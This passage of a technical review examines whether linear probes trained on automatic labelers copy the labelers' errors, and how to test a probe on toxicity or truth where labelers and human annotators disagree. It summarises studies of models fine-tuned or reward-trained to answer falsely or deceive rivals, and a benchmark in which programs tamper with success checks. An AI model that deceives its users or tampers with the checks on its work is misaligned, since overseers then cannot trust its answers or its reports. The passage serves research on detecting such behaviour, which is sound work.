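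They warn that their experiments may understate the danger of imitation when the labels come from people. Training on human writing teaches the GPT-4 models to predict what people would say, whereas nobody trained them to predict what a smaller model would say. Their activations may therefore represent human judgment quite clearly. The alignment literature uses the term "human simulator" for a system that, after training on human labels, reports what a human judge would answer instead of what is true. Suppose someone trains a truth probe on statements that annotators have marked true or false. For most statements, "true" and "people would call this true" give the same label. Where the annotators share a misconception, only the second matches the labels, so fitting the labels better moves the probe towards predicting what people would call true.

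The concern also applies to automatic labelers. Most language-model judges have learned from human text and ratings, so a probe could nearly match their labels by learning to predict ordinary human opinion.

### What has theory added since 2023?

A 2024 result by Charikar and colleagues relates the improvement over the labeler to a quantity that one can measure without correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) states it as

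student's error ≤ labeler's error − (misfit − ε)

where the student is the model trained on the labels, the misfit is the student's average disagreement with them, and ε is a remainder that is small in favorable cases. The bound seems to offer a test without human annotation, since more disagreement with the labeler would mean more improvement on it. But it typically assumes that the student is capable of representing the correct answers. A probe may also disagree with its labeler because the activations lack the necessary information, and that kind of disagreement is no improvement.

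Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, separate the two kinds for linear learners on fixed activations, such as ridge regression, with squared error as the measure. In the simplest case the correct answers are a function f of the text, and the labeler gives f + d, where d is its error. Split each into the part that a linear function of the activations can express, f₁ and d₁, and the part that it cannot, f₂ and d₂. With unlimited data, a probe trained on the labels learns f₁ + d₁. Writing |d₁|² for the average square of d₁, and likewise for the others,

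labeler's error = |d₁|² + |d₂|²

probe's error = |f₂|² + |d₁|²

The probe repeats exactly the part of the labeler's error that its activations can express. It beats its labeler only if |d₂|², the labeler error it filters out, is larger than |f₂|², the part of the correct answer it loses. If the activations can express the correct answer completely, f₂ is zero and the improvement equals the misfit, as in the 2024 bound.

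This explains the SciQ results fairly well. Labelers that use a subset of the same activations make errors that the probe can almost fully express, so it filters out almost none of them. It also shows that a labeler's accuracy is a poor guide to the student's accuracy. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the labelers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

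Another of Li and Cai's examples shows why it is hard to avoid human labels. It describes two possible worlds with the same texts, activations, labels and trained probe, but different correct answers. In one, the labeler's squared error is 3.25 and the probe's is 4.25, so the probe is worse than its labeler. In the other, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the probe is better. No amount of unlabeled text can distinguish these worlds. Correct labels for some examples can, and they show that the number required need not grow with the number of activation entries. Their theory doesn't strictly cover logistic regression or yes-or-no accuracy, but the same problem arises there, because anything one can calculate without the correct answers stays the same whatever those answers are.

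Much of the other theory is about why a student fails to absorb errors that it could in principle express. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts the explanations by whether they rely on the student's greater capacity, on stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights, for example) or on stopping training early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyzes early stopping. In its model, the student first learns the components of the labels that correspond to the target, and training ends before it has learned much of the rest. Du and colleagues' networks likewise learned correct sums before wrong ones. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* adds a case where the student still fails to absorb errors, although none of the usual explanations applies. The labeler and student are the same type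 of linear model, without regularization, and the student trains to convergence. In this case, the number of examples the labeler labels becomes important.

Logistic-regression probes normally train to convergence, so early stopping rarely keeps them from learning the labeler's mistakes. Limited data and regularization may, but both also make the probe worse at learning the concept. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, a model that fits its labels would imitate the labeler perfectly. A linear probe can do this only as far as a linear function of the activations can reproduce the labeler's answers. Still, more labels from the same labeler reduce the effect of random errors and may make the probe repeat more of the systematic ones.

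### Experiments that create disagreement on purpose

A probe can also go wrong when every training label is correct, if some other property matches the concept throughout the training data. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a particular false rule when it contained Bob. When the prompt contained Bob, a model judged whether a review was positive by checking for any word from a list of positive words, and on addition problems it accepted a result whose first digit was one too high.

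They trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice's name. On these prompts, the model's answer matches the correct answer, so the labels fit both "what is true" and "what the model will say". They then applied the probes to prompts with Bob's name and scored them only on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ. An AUROC of 1 would mean that the probe tracked the correct answers, and 0 would mean that it tracked Bob's.

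The probes mostly followed the correct answers. The best method compares the activations for two versions of a prompt, one ending in each possible answer. It recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, including those where the two agree. The same method reached an AUROC of 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. Probes on middle layers tended to follow the correct answers, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

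They also ran the experiment in reverse, which is closer to the case of an unreliable labeler. Probes trained on Bob's false labels in Bob's contexts did not switch to the correct answers in Alice's contexts, although the model's output did. A probe trained on consistent errors can therefore keep reproducing them even where the model answers correctly.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a far less reassuring result from a similar design. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On trials with an ally, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are always identical, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". A truth probe trained only on these trials is therefore the same as one trained to detect the prescribed answer. On trials with a rival,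 the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to always deceive rivals, the final-layer probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. This means it ranked the rival trials almost perfectly by the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. So the activations still contained the truth, and the ally-only probe had learned to detect something that coincided with it during training. Adding rival trials also roughly doubled the number of training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The 1.000 therefore shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement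 came from separating the two labels. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may also be detecting a stored copy rather than anything like the model's belief.

Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under the same instructions. One probe had been trained under those instructions and the other under different ones. Both were right on every held-out ally trial, but on the rival trials the first had an AUROC for truth of 0.080 and the second had one of 0.986.

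The two studies are more consistent than their headline figures suggest. In the models where Jayabahu's final-layer probes were reversed, probes on earlier layers scored 1.000 even when trained on ally trials alone. This matches Mallen and colleagues' results, which favored middle layers. Final-layer probes also weren't reversed in every model. They scored 0.815 and 0.969 in two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. When two properties coincide throughout the training data, which one the probe follows seems to depend on the layer, the model and the instructions, and it can't be checked using the training labels.

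### What carries over to real labelers?

In these designs, the probe's training data fit both readings equally well, but data from a real labeler usually don't. Each time the labeler makes a mistake in the training data, a probe that repeats the mistake gets a lower training loss. Training therefore favors copying the labeler's mistakes, a pressure that was absent when probes were trained on Alice's answers or on ally trials.

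Developers who label data with GPT-4o mini or a toxicity classifier don't know how its errors are structured, whereas experimenters choose which labels to flip and can compare the result with the correct answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that much of the machine-learning literature treats label errors as purely random, although decades of research in other fields suggests that they often have structure, for example because some items are harder to judge than others. An automatic labeler's errors probably have more structure than people's, since one fixed program makes all of them in response to the text. Khan and Misri offer a small piece of evidence. When a second language model relabeled their test examples, it disagreed on 3.5% of them. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on questions with named options, it picked the same plausible wrong option that had done more damage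 than random noise. Either language model could have been wrong in these disagreements.

A linear probe can learn a labeler's systematic error only if the model's activations encode features that predict the error, in a form the probe can use. Activations very likely encode identity words, profanity and hedged phrasing, which are basic properties of a text. But some errors come from information that the probed model never sees, as when an automatic judge compares answers with a faulty reference answer. The probe can learn those errors only if the faults in the reference follow a pattern that is visible in the question or the answer.

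A probe's b can exceed 1 − a even if the probe hasn't learned the labeler's mistakes. Labelers err more often on ambiguous or demanding texts, and a probe probably will too, even if it was trained on perfect labels. The benchmark b = 1 − a is therefore reliable only when errors are random across all texts, and a value somewhat above it is weak evidence that the probe has learned the labeler's mistakes.

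The finding that larger models repeat fewer errors may not apply to probing projects. Burns and colleagues always used a labeler that was weaker than the model trained on its labels. Probing projects often do the opposite, as when GPT-4o labels passages for a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A stronger labeler should make fewer mistakes, but these experiments don't show whether a probe on a weaker model's activations would repeat a larger or smaller share of them. The recovered gaps of 58% and 42% in the AlexNet experiment were also measured with just one labeler and two networks, so a developer can't use them to predict b for a toxicity probe.

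## How is a probe tested on examples where the labeler and humans disagree?

No published figure predicts how often a given toxicity probe will repeat its labeler's mistakes, so a developer has to measure it. The developer collects texts that the labeler got wrong, runs the probe on them, and counts how often the probe gives the labeler's answer. The hard part is choosing those texts fairly and ruling out other explanations for the result.

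### Running the test

The developer first fixes the labeler's version, its threshold and, if it is a language model, its prompt. These must be the ones that produced the training labels, because changing any of them changes which examples count as mistakes. A hosted classifier can change without its users noticing, and *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) repeats a complaint that Google's Perspective toxicity scorer sometimes did. Even a fixed model and prompt can give slightly different labels from run to run. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label about 60,000 news comments twice, and 2.4% of the labels changed. The developer should therefore save the labels from one run and use those throughout.

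The developer also freezes the probe, including its layer and threshold. The choice of layer could determine the result, since probes on middle layers tend to follow the correct answer and those on later layers sometimes follow the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose a layer without using disputed examples. They took the earliest one whose AUROC exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin, on validation data like the training data. Retraining the probe for every condition can also mislead. Jayabahu tested truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B under 14 versions of its instructions. Probes retrained for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the AUROC of a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

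Next, the developer draws a pool of texts that were not used to train the probe, choose its layer or set its threshold. The probe's training data should still contain the ordinary mix of agreements and disagreements. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The study tested whether a model's activations reveal more about the correctness of its own answers than another model's activations do. The researchers trained their probes on all kinds of questions and scored them on the full test set, then only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, each model's label is the reverse of the other's, so a probe trained on them alone could predict one label by detecting the other and inverting it.

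Annotators then label the pool without seeing the labeler's or the probe's answers. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of emotion labeling, two annotators first checked 40 text fragments with a language model's labels in view and later worked without them. Hiding the labels lowered agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer. The extra time is worthwhile for this test because an annotator who sees a wrong label may accept it. The labeler's mistake would then be counted as an agreement, and a probe that copied it would be scored as correct.

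The developer also needs a rule for combining several annotations into one human reference label, and should write it down before anyone sees the probe's outputs. Yue counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its annotators called it toxic or very toxic. About two thirds of the comments had four annotators, and a two-two split among them counts as toxic under this rule but would count as harmless under one that required more than half. Someone who chose between these rules after scoring the probe could move such comments into or out of the disagreement set to get a better result.

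### Splitting the mistakes by direction

The disagreement set contains two kinds of labeler mistake. A false positive is a text that humans call harmless and the labeler calls toxic, and a false negative is a text that humans call toxic and the labeler calls harmless. With two classes, departing from the labeler on these texts means agreeing with the humans, so

accuracy against humans on the disagreement set = 1 − b

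AUROC behaves the same way. Against the human labels, it is the chance that a randomly chosen false negative gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false positive, with ties counting one half. The AUROC against the labeler is one minus that. A probe that ranks every false positive above every false negative, as the labeler does, has an AUROC of 0 against the human labels, and a probe that doesn't separate the two groups has an AUROC of 0.5.

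A single value of b for the whole set can be misleading. Suppose the labeler has made 300 mistakes on the pool.

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference label | harmless | toxic |
| Labeler's label | toxic | harmless |
| Number of texts | 200 | 100 |
| Probe answers "toxic" | 150 (75%) | 80 (80%) |
| Probe repeats the mistake | 150 (75%) | 20 (20%) |

The probe answers "toxic" for 75% of the labeler's 200 false positives and 80% of its 100 false negatives, so it barely separates the two groups. It repeats 170 of the 300 mistakes, or 57%, but this mostly reflects the mix of mistakes rather than a tendency to follow the labeler. If there had been 100 false positives and 200 false negatives, the same rates would have given 115 repeated mistakes, or 38%, and the probe would have seemed to follow the humans.

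The difference between the two rates doesn't depend on the mix:

separation = share of false negatives flagged − share of false positives flagged

The score is +1 for a probe that always matches the humans and −1 for one that always matches the labeler. Here it is 0.05, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10, so the data are compatible with no separation.

The numbers of false positives and false negatives often differ greatly. The difference equals the number of texts the labeler flags minus the number humans call toxic. In Yue's data, Haiku called 22% of comments toxic and the human annotators 7.6%, so false positives outnumbered false negatives by about 14% of all comments, or roughly 180,000 out of 1.25 million. A pooled b for a probe trained on these labels would mostly describe its behavior on false positives.

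One group of disagreements can also be nearly empty. Fujikawa and Sato compared GPT-5 mini's labels with human truth labels on 1,853 answers and found about 87 disagreements. GPT-5 mini marked as correct only 0.46% of the answers that humans called incorrect, which is at most eight answers. The other 79 or more disagreements were answers that humans called correct and GPT-5 mini marked as incorrect. Eight cases are too few to establish how a probe treats the errors GPT-5 mini missed, and an AUROC on this disagreement set would depend heavily on them.

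*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses a comparison that avoids this problem because it needs no false negatives. In its datasets, automatic checks can report success although the task has failed. In one dataset, short Python programs may remove a diamond from a vault, and some also alter the functions that check whether it is there. When every check passes, the example is a real positive if the diamond is still there and a fake positive if it is gone. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a real positive above a fake one. For toxicity, this is the chance that a probe ranks a comment that both the labeler and humans call toxic above one that only the labeler calls toxic. A probe that exactly copied the labeler's yes-or-no labels would score 0.5 on this comparison, because it would give real and fake positives the same score,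 but it would score 0 on the disagreement set.

The last step is to score the probe on similar comments where the labeler and humans agree. The probe may flag many harmless comments that resemble the 200 false positives, whether or not the labeler flags them. So for each false positive, the developer finds a comment of similar length, topic and annotator votes that both the labeler and humans label harmless. If the probe flags 10% of these matched comments but 75% of the false positives, its outputs depend strongly on whatever caused the labeler's errors. If it flags 70% of the matched comments, it wrongly flags this kind of comment in general, and the labeler's errors explain little of the 75% rate. For false negatives, the developer uses matched comments that both the labeler and humans label toxic.

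### Controls

One control is a probe trained on human labels, using the same activations as the original probe. It shows whether those activations contain enough information to classify the disputed texts correctly. If it succeeds where the labeler-trained probe fails, the labeler's labels caused the failure. If both fail, the activations may lack the information, the texts may be too hard, or the probe may be too simple.

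The models of Mallen and colleagues, which answered falsely whenever the prompt named Bob, illustrate the first outcome. Probes trained on false labels in Bob's contexts set the floor, and probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts set the ceiling. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts closed 98% of the gap between them. The correct answer was thus about as easy to read from the activations when the model answered falsely as when it answered correctly.

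Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found something similar with real mistakes. They used LLMBar, a benchmark built so that the better of two answers is the less polished one. Fifty language-model judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, but probes trained on the judges' activations to predict the human labels agreed 84.6% of the time. The probes must therefore have been right in more than 70% of the cases the judges got wrong.

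A probe trained on human labels can also learn a shortcut. On LLMBar, always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and several other surface features, the probes' accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the activations contained information about more than length, but the original accuracy overstates how well the probes detected quality.

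A labeler-trained probe can be scored by where it falls between a floor and a ceiling, as Mallen and colleagues did, but the score is unreliable when the two are close. On their task about capital cities, the floor was an AUROC of 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and one method scored −8.43. Reporting the AUROCs themselves avoids this problem.

The two probes also need the same number of training examples. Otherwise, a difference between them could reflect sample size as well as label quality. The number of human labels required can be small. Wehner and Fritz trained each of their toxicity probes on 500 replies, so human labels for 500 replies would have been enough.

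One control is a **probe trained on randomly flipped labels**. The developer takes the same human labels and randomly flips some in each class, matching the labeler's error rate for that class. If the labeler wrongly flags 2% of harmless comments and misses 10% of toxic ones, the developer flips 2% of the harmless labels and 10% of the toxic ones. This probe is trained on as many wrong labels as the labeler-trained probe, but within each class nothing in the text predicts which labels are wrong, so it can't learn the labeler's systematic errors. Any mistakes it shares with the labeler must come from the difficulty of the texts, the noise or the activations.

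If a probe trained on randomly flipped labels repeats 40% of the false positives and one trained on the labeler's labels repeats 75%, the 35 percentage point difference comes from the pattern in the labeler's mistakes. This comparison is more reliable than the benchmark b = 1 − a, which assumes that disputed texts are no harder than others. Schmalwasser and colleagues, and Khan and Misri, compared random with patterned errors in this way, but they scored whole test sets rather than only the labeler's mistakes.

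The probe can be compared with a text classifier trained to copy the labeler from the text alone, without the probed model's activations. If the classifier repeats about as many of the labeler's mistakes as the probe does, the wording of the texts is enough to explain the result, and the probe's errors are not evidence of anything particular to the model. If the probe repeats many more of them, the activations may contain something the classifier couldn't learn from the text, such as a misconception that the labeler and the model share.

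Afzal and colleagues compared their probes with a text-only classifier when predicting whether Llama-3.1-8B would solve a mathematics problem. Before the model had written anything, the probes' accuracy against human labels was 60.0% on algebra problems, 76.4% on olympiad problems and 69.1% on school problems. A classifier built on the older language model BERT scored 53.5%, 69.1% and 66.2%. The activations therefore provided some useful information beyond what the BERT classifier got from the question's wording. But these accuracies cover whole test sets, so we can't tell from them whether the probes or the BERT classifier repeated more of the labeler's mistakes.

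The text classifier may pick up cues that have little to do with the concept. When Mistral-7B got an algebra problem wrong, it often suggested that the problem was faulty. Afzal and colleagues think BERT used these remarks. Its accuracy was 71.8% on Mistral's complete answers and 50.6% on Llama's.

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained RoBERTa text classifiers on labels from two Qwen2.5 models. Both the labelers and the classifiers did worse on rare classes. The classifiers may have copied the labelers' mistakes, or rare classes may be hard to classify. Counting the mistakes they shared would have helped distinguish these explanations.

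Their results also show why one training run isn't enough. They trained each classifier five times on a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets. All five runs agreed on 88.5% of the test tweets when trained on human labels, 77% with labels from the larger Qwen model, and 47% with labels from the smaller one. Retraining a linear probe with logistic regression on the same data gives almost the same probe, so the developer should instead vary the training sample and report the spread in b.

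*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which assign each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with low selectivity can learn random labels nearly as well as real ones, so its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the activations. For whole texts, a developer could assign a random label to each topic or each opening word.

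Abdelwahab and colleagues cite this work but checked their concept probes differently, by training probes on randomized labels and testing them on the original ones. A probe trained this way has learned nothing about the original labels, so it should score near 50% however flexible it is. Neither check shows whether a probe tracks the labeler or the concept. Control tasks reveal memorization of arbitrary labels, but a labeler's systematic mistakes are not arbitrary, so a simple, highly selective probe could still repeat all of them.

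### Reading the result

The two flagging rates narrow down the possible explanations.

| False positives flagged | False negatives flagged | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Most | The probe follows the human labels |
| Most | Few | The probe has learned the labeler's mistakes, or the probed model shares them |
| Most | Most | The threshold is low, or the probe detects a property common to both groups |
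| Few | Few | The threshold is high, or the probe detects a property that both groups lack |
| About half | About half | The texts are too hard for the probe |

Difficulty is a serious concern because labelers and humans disagree most often on borderline cases. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which studied whether language models give in to pressure from users, compared an automatic judge with human labels on 152 responses. Most disagreements were between neighboring categories, such as holding firm and partly giving in. On 30 responses with two annotators, the humans agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the judge. *Beyond Social Pressure* concludes that ambiguity caused most of the disagreement, though 30 responses is a small sample. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a dataset with 100 annotations per example. Models were almost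 perfect on examples where the annotators agreed and no better than chance where they didn't.

Ashuach and colleagues also found much lower AUROCs on questions where two models' results differed than on the full test set, which they attribute to greater uncertainty on such questions. A similar drop on a labeler's disagreement set would therefore not show that the probe tracks the labeler. But difficulty alone only moves the probe's answers towards chance, with a separation near 0 and an AUROC near 0.5, so it would not explain a clearly negative separation or an AUROC well below 0.5.

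A probe may repeat the labeler's mistakes because the probed model already represents them. For example, the model and the labeler may both have learned from similar text that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. A probe that reads the model's representation of that claim would then repeat the mistake even if every training label were correct. There seems to be no published test of this for probes. A developer could train another probe only on examples where the labeler and humans agree, then apply it to the examples where they disagree. If this probe still matches the labeler, wrong training labels can't be the cause, because its training data contains no labeler mistakes. This would not prove that the model represents the labeler's mistake, because the labeler's and humans' labels are identical throughout the training data (Jayabahu's perfect aliasing) and the probe could have learned some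 other property that fits both.

Asking a model directly is less reliable than probing its activations. The models Mukherjee and Sitaram used as judges gave wrong verdicts on pairs of answers that probes on the models' activations often judged correctly. Mukherjee and Sitaram stress that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can read from its activations.

A shifted threshold is easier to detect. A probe whose threshold maximizes accuracy on the labeler's labels tends to flag about as many texts as the labeler does. If the labeler is much stricter than people, as Haiku was, the probe will flag many harmless texts even if it ranks all texts correctly. The developer can raise the probe's threshold until it flags as many texts as humans call toxic, and then count again. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so if AUROC is high and the separation is low, the threshold is the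 problem.

The same adjustment helps to characterize the labeler. When the labeler flags exactly as many texts as humans do, it makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. Yue compared seven language models at the annotators' rate. All seven still flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words, such as "you" and "your", 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as harmless comments with none, so strictness can't explain their errors. But the main test should keep the labeler's original threshold, because that threshold produced the labels the probe learned from.

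The probe may also track a third property that overlaps with both the labeler's judgments and the concept. Profanity is the property most often suspected, and *Something Just Like TRuST* notes that critics blame Perspective's false positives on its reliance on swear words. Yue's results suggest that second-person address could be another. At its own threshold, Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. The corresponding figures for a single human annotator were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

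This could produce the numbers in the example above. Suppose 150 of the 200 false positives and 80 of the 100 false negatives address another commenter as "you", and the probe flags exactly those 230. The probe is then detecting direct address rather than following the labeler or the humans. Splitting each group by whether the text contains "you" would show this, which the pooled 57% does not.

When a third property is common among the false positives and rare among the false negatives, a probe that tracks it will seem to imitate the labeler. Texts where the labeler doesn't follow the property can separate the two explanations. For example, some comments contain "you" but the labeler correctly calls them harmless. A probe will flag these if it tracks direct address, but not if it tracks the labeler. The developer should therefore make the unmatched comparison before matching agreements to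 false positives on a suspected property, because matching removes the difference the test is meant to detect.

Editing the text gives more direct evidence. Toxicity appeared to rise with the depth of a reply in a thread under Haiku's labels, but fell slightly under human labels. Deeper replies address someone more often, and when Yue rewrote "you" in the third person, two thirds of the false rise disappeared. A developer could make the same edit, run the new text through the model and check whether the probe's score falls. If it falls sharply while annotators judge the edited text much as before, the probe depends on the pronoun.

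### The closest published tests

No published study appears to run this whole test for toxicity or truthfulness, but several include large parts of it. Mallen and colleagues use the scoring method and compare against a probe trained on correct labels, but their false labels follow invented rules. Roger and colleagues also designed the failures their detectors had to find. *Masked by Consensus* uses real disagreements, but between two models' results rather than between a labeler and human annotators. Mukherjee and Sitaram have real labeler mistakes and probes trained on human labels, but they don't compare a probe trained on the judges' verdicts. Jia and Mu scored a judge-trained probe against people, but on different examples from those used to measure its agreement with the judge, which leaves b uncertain.

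Afzal and colleagues come closest to this test for the correctness of answers. They had probes trained on GPT-4o mini's labels, human labels for the test answers, and a text classifier for comparison. They report accuracy against the human labels only for each whole test set, which is compatible with any value of b. On the algebra problems, GPT-4o mini disagreed with the students on 9.1% of answers. A probe with 60.0% accuracy there could have repeated all of GPT-4o mini's mistakes if it matched 66% of the correct labels, or none of them if it matched 56%. Counting the probe's answers on the 91 disputed ones would show what share of the mistakes it repeated, to within about ten percentage points. They have released their code and data, so the count may need no new annotation.

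Wehner and Fritz trained toxicity probes on a classifier's labels but did not evaluate them against human labels. Yue released human and language-model labels for the same 1.25 million comments but trained no probes on them. A researcher could use these labels to train a toxicity probe on Haiku's answers, test it on the comments where Haiku and humans disagree, and train the human-label and random-flip controls. The result would apply to comments written by people, so testing a probe that monitors a model's own replies would still require human labels for those replies.

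## Where do toxicity classifiers and human readers disagree?

To build a toxicity disagreement set, a developer needs to know which kinds of text the labeler gets wrong. Most of the evidence concerns Jigsaw's Perspective, which was the usual toxicity labeler for almost a decade. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that used it to filter language models' training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Sometimes Perspective both selected the data and graded the result, much as one RoBERTa classifier provided the labels for Wehner and Fritz's probes and also graded their models.

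### What does a Perspective score mean?

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion, which is nearly the wording Detoxify's annotators used. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), three to ten crowd workers rated each comment in the training data, and the training label was the fraction who called it toxic.

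Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas the instructions let raters call a comment toxic for either reason. A rude joke that bothers nobody may be toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. If a developer writes new annotation guidelines from the published definition, some of the resulting disagreements with Perspective will come from the change in rules rather than from classifier errors.

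The score runs from 0 to 1 and expresses a probability, not a severity. As Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a text that scores 0.7 is not more severely toxic than one that scores 0.5. The classifier is only more certain about it. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized the scores to a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. If a share π of some other collection is toxic and nothing else differs, a score of s corresponds to a probability of

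sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

If 10% of the comments are toxic, a comment scored 0.7 has a 21% probability of being toxic, and one scored 0.9 has a 50% probability. A developer who labels every comment above 0.7 as toxic should then expect many false positives, even if the classifier works as designed.

Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation doesn't mention. If a long reply turns abusive near the end, Perspective will miss the abuse, but a probe that averages activations over the whole reply may not.

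### Text from detoxified language models

Welbl and colleagues tested whether language models that Perspective rated as less toxic also seemed less toxic to people. They tried three ways of making a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic: removing documents with high Perspective scores from its training data, discarding outputs that a second classifier scored as toxic, and steering the model away from toxic text with a linear probe on its final layer. Under the strongest combinations, the chance that Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt above 0.5 fell from 44% to 1%.

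For each version of the model, annotators then read 300 continuations along with their prompts. At least three of the 49 annotators judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt. Because high scores had become rare, Welbl and colleagues drew 15% of the texts from those that scored above 0.75 and another 15% from those between 0.5 and 0.75. They later reweighted the ratings to correct for this oversampling. For instance, if 1% of all continuations scored above 0.75 but 15% of the annotated ones did, each of those would count one fifteenth as much in the average.

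The annotators often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for the unmodified model's text and 0.48 for all versions together. Welbl and colleagues call this level of agreement fair and similar to that in earlier studies of toxicity.

For the unmodified model, people were more likely to call a text toxic the higher its Perspective score was. For the strongly detoxified versions, most continuations that scored above 0.75 were false positives. This effect grew with the strength of the intervention, but the evidence for the strongest intervention is thin. When Welbl and colleagues combined all three methods, only three annotated texts scored above 0.75.

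A drop in the amount of toxic text alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a labeler catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a model writes 500 toxic texts in 10,000, the labeler makes 95 false positives and 100 false negatives, and 81% of its flags are correct. If the model writes only 50, the labeler makes about 100 false positives and 10 false negatives, and only 29% of its flags are correct. So for a well-behaved chatbot, the examples where the labeler and humans disagree may be almost entirely false positives, even if the labeler makes both kinds of mistake equally often on internet comments.

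The false positives often mentioned identity. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unmodified model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, the word appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 continuations to estimate how many of these flags were wrong, and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

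A classifier can learn this error even from accurate labels. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that Jigsaw's team had checked the human labels for accuracy, but users still found the problem later. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that the labels on comments with identity terms were mostly correct, and attributes the error to the imbalance that Dixon and colleagues had described. A control probe trained on human labels could learn the same error, so its training sample needs many harmless comments that mention gay people, Muslims and other groups.

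### Comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", with five people rating each comment. In a pilot, raters had disagreed most about comments that Perspective scored between 0.5 and 0.8, so the researchers took half of the sample from that range. They counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic", and Perspective's label as toxic if the score was above 0.75.

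| Perspective score | Share of the sample | Perspective's label | Agreement with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 15% | harmless | 93% to 98% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 20% | harmless | 85% to 90% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 30% | harmless | 76% to 81% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 20% | either | 50% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 10% | toxic | 37% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 5% | toxic | 51% |

Kumar and colleagues give 45% instead of 51% for the top band in one place. The typical gap between the score and the average rating (both from 0 to 1) also grew with the score, from 0.12 in the lowest band to 0.55 in the two highest.

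These figures imply that Perspective and the median rater disagreed on about 28% of the comments, or some 30,000, with more than 9,000 in each direction. The researchers have released the ratings, so anyone with a probe trained on Perspective's labels could use these comments as a disagreement set. Kumar and colleagues deliberately chose contested comments, so the 28% doesn't estimate the error rate on ordinary comments. The counts also depend on the human cutoff, which treats a comment that most raters found "slightly toxic" as harmless. A lower cutoff would remove some of the false positives and add some false negatives.

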